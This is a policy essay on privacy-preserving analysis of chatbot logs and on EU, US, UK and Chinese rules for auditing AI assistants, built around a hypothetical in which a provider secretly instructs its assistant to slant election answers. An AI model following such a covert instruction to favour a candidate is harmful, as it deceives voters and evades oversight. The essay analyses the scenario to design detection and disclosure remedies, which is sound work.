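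Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the pilot's results, but they could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) describe how they extracted private medical details from artificial conversations in their own copy of the system. They dispute that Anthropic's audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind impractical against its real records.

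The audit assumed an outsider working only from published results and did not address a hostile government. Anthropic's description of the threats excludes the company's internal use of the software and its general handling of user data. It also treats patterns in large populations as legitimate research findings. But police could use a published rise in questions about protests in one city to decide where to go, even if the data identified nobody. Companies could reduce that risk by releasing statistics on political topics only for large regions and after a delay.

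Differential privacy offers stronger protection for individuals. It adds random noise so that the published results would be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data were included. A number called ε limits how much that likelihood can differ. With ε = 1, including a person can make any given result at most e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely. At that setting, if each person contributes one conversation, a standard method of adding noise typically changes a count by one or two. That would barely affect a count of 5,000 slanted answers, but it would make a count of one useless to a government looking for a particular person.

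*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a Google system that works this way. It selects keywords that many conversations share, and the model that writes the summaries receives only those keywords. In a test of whether an attacker could tell that a sensitive conversation was in the data, the attack scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Against a simplified imitation of Anthropic's method without privacy protections, it scored 0.58. Neither system leaked much in this test, so the main advantage of Google's approach is its mathematical guarantee. Stronger privacy settings reduced detail, producing fewer and less precise groups.

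Noise in the published totals does not stop a company, or a government that controls it, from reading the original conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a way to prevent that, which Google uses to analyse transcripts from its Recorder app. The phone encrypts each transcript and specifies which analyses may decrypt it. The analysis runs inside a protected part of a computer chip that Google cannot read, and it outputs only noisy totals. The software is public, so outsiders can check what it does. A government that wanted a different analysis would have to get Google to change this software, which would be hard to do secretly.

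Applying this to ChatGPT or Claude would be harder. Recorder transcripts start on the user's phone, whereas conversations with an assistant normally go to the company's computers to be answered. To keep the company from reading them, the assistant would have to run inside protected hardware. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses.

Refusing all monitoring would not make chatbots private. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) reports that 21 of the 42 chatbot websites tested sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the exact words users typed. Many sites also passed on email addresses, which can link a conversation to a named person. Advertising companies may therefore receive details that the researchers in Anthropic's pilot never saw.

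A hostile government may also slant the answers itself by pressuring an AI company to favour its candidates. A ban on examining what the assistant tells people would then help that government. Chat histories donated by users are the best safeguard in this case, because researchers can get them without the company's cooperation. Researchers could score the answers on the donor's device and collect only the scores, so there would be no central archive of conversations for the government to seize.

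## What the law lets outsiders see

Anthropic gave researchers access to its records voluntarily and could stop at any time. Only a law can make such access mandatory. The European Union has gone furthest. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request unpublished data about ChatGPT. The main laws elsewhere deal with self-harm, children or catastrophic accidents, and would not require a company to disclose that it had slanted its answers before an election.

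### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

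OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service creates, pay for a yearly independent audit, give researchers data and publish an archive of its advertisements. Under the act, the risk assessment must cover negative effects on elections and civic discourse, and consider both the design of the service and deliberate manipulation by others (Council of the European Union, 2022). As written, that includes a slanted system prompt and planted sources.

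However, the designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. It is based on the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, 159.1 million, and many answers involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, repeats an example from Politico: the act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when they discuss whom to vote for, which is the conversation that people running an influence operation would most want to reach.

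Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" that the act also makes a company assess. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission claims the power to investigate related systems where applicable, which supports their argument. A strict division between search and chat would also be hard to apply. ChatGPT now chooses automatically when to search, so the law could cover some answers in a single conversation about an election but not others.

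The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between Search and Platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores custom GPTs, specialised versions of the chatbot that users build. That reading would help with persuasive chatbots that outsiders publish on ChatGPT. But Stan points out that platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, and that OpenAI might have welcomed a label implying that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's content.

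Chatbots inside other large services can fall under the act too. The Commission said in 2025 that the act could cover AI models built into a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The Commission is already investigating Grok, which is part of X. Most companion apps are too small to be designated. Even Character.AI has less than half as many users worldwide as it would need in the EU alone.

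### What researchers can ask for, and how long it takes

Article 40 of the act gives researchers two routes to data. The easier one is open to nonprofits as well as universities and covers whatever is publicly accessible on a service, which on a social network means public posts. It offers little on ChatGPT because conversations there are private.

The other route, explained in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), covers unpublished data. A researcher at a research institution applies to a national regulator, showing that the project concerns a risk named in the act and promising to publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company is based decides, and for ChatGPT that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not, and can take longer if it gives reasons.

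The regulator also decides how researchers will see the data. For sensitive material, it can require them to run their analysis inside a secure system without taking any data away. A team could therefore ask for totals similar to those in Anthropic's pilot, such as how often answers about an election favoured each party, or how often they cited sites on a list of known propaganda outlets. The Weizenbaum Institute says researchers can also request internal documentation, which might include old system prompts.

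Nobody has yet tested this on an assistant's conversations. On social media, the route to public data has worked badly. In its first year, researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. The Commission issued preliminary findings that X, in 2024, and Meta and TikTok, in October 2025, had not given researchers adequate access. The route to unpublished data is better in that a regulator, not the company, approves the researcher, but most of the work falls on Ireland, where most of the large companies are based.

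Public reports will take longer. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, a company's first audit is due a year after its duties begin, and the company must publish it, along with that year's risk assessment, within three months of receiving it. ChatGPT's first public reports are therefore due around April 2028. OpenAI will send its first risk assessment, due in January 2027, to the Commission and the Irish regulator, but never has to publish it.

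The advertising archive will be available sooner. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe in August 2026, on cards below the answers. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) describes how advertisers supply "context hints" about the conversations they want to appear beside. She argues that the archive should include these hints, because they would show whether a company had asked to reach people discussing their health or relationships. OpenAI may object that the act mentions groups of people, while a hint describes a topic. OpenAI bans political advertisements in ChatGPT, so outsiders will learn little about campaigns from the archive unless that policy changes.

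Large services must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory might meet this requirement. The switch would also help auditors, because a volunteer could ask the same political question with memory on and off and compare the answers. Even with memory off, though, ChatGPT would still adapt to what the person had revealed earlier in the same conversation.

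### The AI Act and the rules on political advertising

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A hidden instruction to favour one candidate might meet most of these conditions. Harm is the difficult one, because the law's preamble mentions damage to health and finances in particular, and a changed vote is neither. The ban gives regulators grounds to punish manipulation they know about, but does not help anyone find it.

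Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Breaking the article's rules can lead to fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A chatbot can follow this rule and still argue for a candidate, and when researchers tested the label, it made practically no difference to persuasion. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the article also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest. That duty applies only to text published to inform the public, so it does not cover private answers.

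The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses the problem more directly. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most capable models, and focuses on the persuasion of large populations, especially over many turns of conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories send their assessments to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The assessments cover what a model could do if it were misused or misbehaved, so they could easily miss a company's own decision to slant its answers.

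The regulation on political advertising, 2024/900, does not govern AI chatbots, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It makes advertisers label political messages, name the sponsor and explain how they used any personal data to choose the audience. It is written for messages that a sponsor pays to place or spreads as part of a campaign. A slanted assistant produces thousands of differently worded answers, none of which is an advertisement that someone could label and file. A chatbot that a party paid for to persuade voters would fit the regulation better, and a court might treat it differently.

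### The United States, Britain and China

American states have concentrated on vulnerable users. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, remind children every three hours to take a break, and publish their procedures for users who talk about suicide. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the figures. New York's companion law requires similar procedures and a reminder every three hours for all users, but no public statistics. Neither law requires operators to disclose what their chatbots tell users about politics.

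California also has an older law against using a bot to influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. It could apply to fake accounts, or to automated campaign texts written as if from a volunteer. It does not apply to an assistant that is openly presented as an AI.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires notice of incidents within 72 hours. Both laws are about catastrophes. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a company could swing an election without meeting it.

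In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm and use what people confide. The answers could reveal a good deal about emotional pressure on users, but the agency keeps individual companies' information confidential and normally publishes only a general report. The agency can also act against deceptive business practices, which might include advertising a neutral assistant while secretly favouring a candidate, but it would first have to discover the deception.

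In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make, as the regulator Ofcom explained in 2024. The act mainly addresses illegal content and harm to children, which do not include a misleading summary of a manifesto. Interference by a foreign state can be illegal content, so the act is more useful against foreign operations than against a company acting on its own. A separate 2025 law lets ministers create a right of access for researchers but leaves the details to later regulations.

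China's rules on human-like AI services address emotional influence most directly. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and told providers to remind users to take a break after two hours. Services with a million registered users would have to submit a security assessment to the authorities. The assessments would give the government information about companion apps that Western regulators lack, but independent researchers would have no access to it. China also requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so its regulator offers little protection against political slant.

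### A provider slants its answers before an election

Suppose an EU country votes on 25 April 2027. On 1 March, the provider of an assistant with ChatGPT's legal status adds an instruction to its system prompt. For questions about this election only, the assistant is to mention one candidate's achievements first and the other's scandals first. The provider deletes the instruction the day after the vote.

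The law requires a company to assess the risks of any new function likely to have a critical effect on elections before introducing it, so it appears to require advance warning. But a company acting in secret would not file that assessment, and it might argue that one line of text isn't a new function.

Suppose a university team notices something odd and applies for data on 8 March. If the regulator takes eighty working days to send its request to the company, the request goes out on 28 June, or later if there are public holidays, and the company can then ask for changes to it. For the request to go out by election day, the team would have had to apply at the start of January, two months before the slant existed.

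| Source of information | Who could learn of the slant | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared questions that outsiders had also asked before 1 March | Anyone | Possibly within days |
| An employee who objects | The Commission or a journalist | At any time |
| The company's risk assessment | The Commission and the Irish regulator, if the company is honest | Before 1 March |
| Data for approved researchers | The researchers, then the public | After 28 June 2027 |
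| The yearly audit | The auditor, then regulators, then the public | January to April 2028 |
| The advertising archive | Nobody, because nobody bought an advertisement | Never |
| The notice that the user is talking to an AI | Nobody | Never |

The two quickest sources hardly depend on these laws. Outside testing would work only if someone had asked the assistant enough questions about this election in advance, and it would show that the answers had changed but not why. The Commission could then demand information or inspect the company, so the law would be most useful for explaining a slant that others had found.

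Later discovery could still deter a company that expects to be exposed within a year, and the fine could be large. But by then the evidence may no longer exist. The act makes companies keep the documents behind their risk assessments for three years but sets no such rule for old system prompts, and users may have deleted the conversations.

In the United States, neither the companion laws nor the frontier laws would require any disclosure in this case. Voters would have to rely on outside tests, a whistleblower or the company's own promises. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for political bias and says it designs ChatGPT not to nudge people by concealing relevant viewpoints. Such commitments are useful if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could make them too.

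### Publishing system prompts and proving they are real

The simplest remedy would be to make providers publish their system prompts, as xAI began to do after the Grok episode. Providers would also have to prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

Cryptography could provide much of that proof. Whenever a company changed a prompt, it would record a fingerprint of the new text in a public log that nobody can alter. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if even one character of the text does. The assistant would run on protected hardware, like the hardware Google uses to analyse voice recordings. This hardware would sign a statement identifying the prompt the assistant had used, and the user's app would check that the statement matched the log. In the case above, either the extra line would appear in the published prompt or the check would fail.

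This would be expensive to apply to every conversation, and it would not reveal a slant the company had trained into the assistant. Prompts also contain more than political instructions, so companies may object that publishing them helps competitors and people who want to get around safeguards. A company could address both objections by publishing the fingerprint immediately and giving the full text only to a regulator, who could check it before an election. The public would then have to trust the regulator, which would be unwise in a country whose government wants the slant.

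A simpler first step would be to require companies to keep every version of their prompts for several years, with the date and the approver's name. In the hypothetical election, these records would have given the auditor evidence to examine, though they would not have warned voters.

### Telling users what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want to extend the logic of the political advertising rules to chatbots, so that users learn both that they are talking to an AI and what the conversation is for. Their experiment supports this, since disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. The rule would suit campaigns and businesses that act openly. An influence operation would lie about its purpose, but the false statement would give prosecutors something simple to prove.

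The researchers raise two difficulties with disclosure. People may stop noticing it if they see it every day. It could also hurt legitimate public communication, because participants who read the instructions thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. A health ministry that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose some trust by being honest about it. That is a real drawback, but letting the ministry hide its purpose might lose it even more trust among people who found out later.

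### Audits, incident reports and shared totals

The Digital Services Act already provides for independent audits, but the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, and ask for tests in the weeks before each national election rather than once a year. The tests could use the controlled comparisons that outside auditors already run, adding the real system prompt and accounts with long histories.

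Incident reports would do for assistants roughly what takedown reports did for social media. A company would have to announce within days that someone had changed its chatbot's political answers without permission, or that many users had received answers based on planted sources. This duty works best against accidents, rogue employees and outside attacks, which the company wants to stop, but it offers little protection against the company's own management.

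Regular totals from the provider's records would show how many people were affected, which tests cannot do. Researchers could already get such totals under Article 40, but only one team at a time. If providers published them on a schedule, as companies do with takedown reports, each team would avoid the 80-working-day wait, and everyone would have figures from before a slant began.

### Objections from privacy, free speech, secrecy and cost

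Privacy is the strongest objection to any measure that involves users' conversations, but it is a weak objection to publishing system prompts or testing a chatbot with invented users, because neither uses anyone's personal data. A cautious legislature could therefore start with those two measures and limit disclosure of data from real conversations to totals for large groups.

Free speech objections to disclosure laws matter most in the United States, where the constitution restricts what the government can force companies to say. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish the instructions a company already gives its assistant is easier to defend, since the company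 would not have to describe or judge anything. Requiring assistants to be neutral would be much harder to defend, and arguably worse, because officials would decide which answers about their own party were balanced.

Companies also invoke trade secrets, but EU rules limit how far they can do so. Commercial interests can justify changing how researchers see the data, for example by requiring the secure system, but do not automatically justify a refusal. A company that blacks out part of a public report must show that few people know the information, that its release would cause serious harm, and that the interest at stake deserves protection. A secret instruction to favour a candidate should fail the last test. However, the company first decides what to black out, and the regulator must then notice that something is missing.

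The cost of audits and data requests would be hardest on small providers. The EU exempts them with a threshold of 45 million users, but this also exempts every companion app below that size and anyone running a downloaded model. A lower threshold for services designed around personal relationships would cover more companion apps, but it would add work for regulators who already struggle with the largest companies. No threshold would affect an operator who runs a persuasive chatbot on its own machines and ignores the law.
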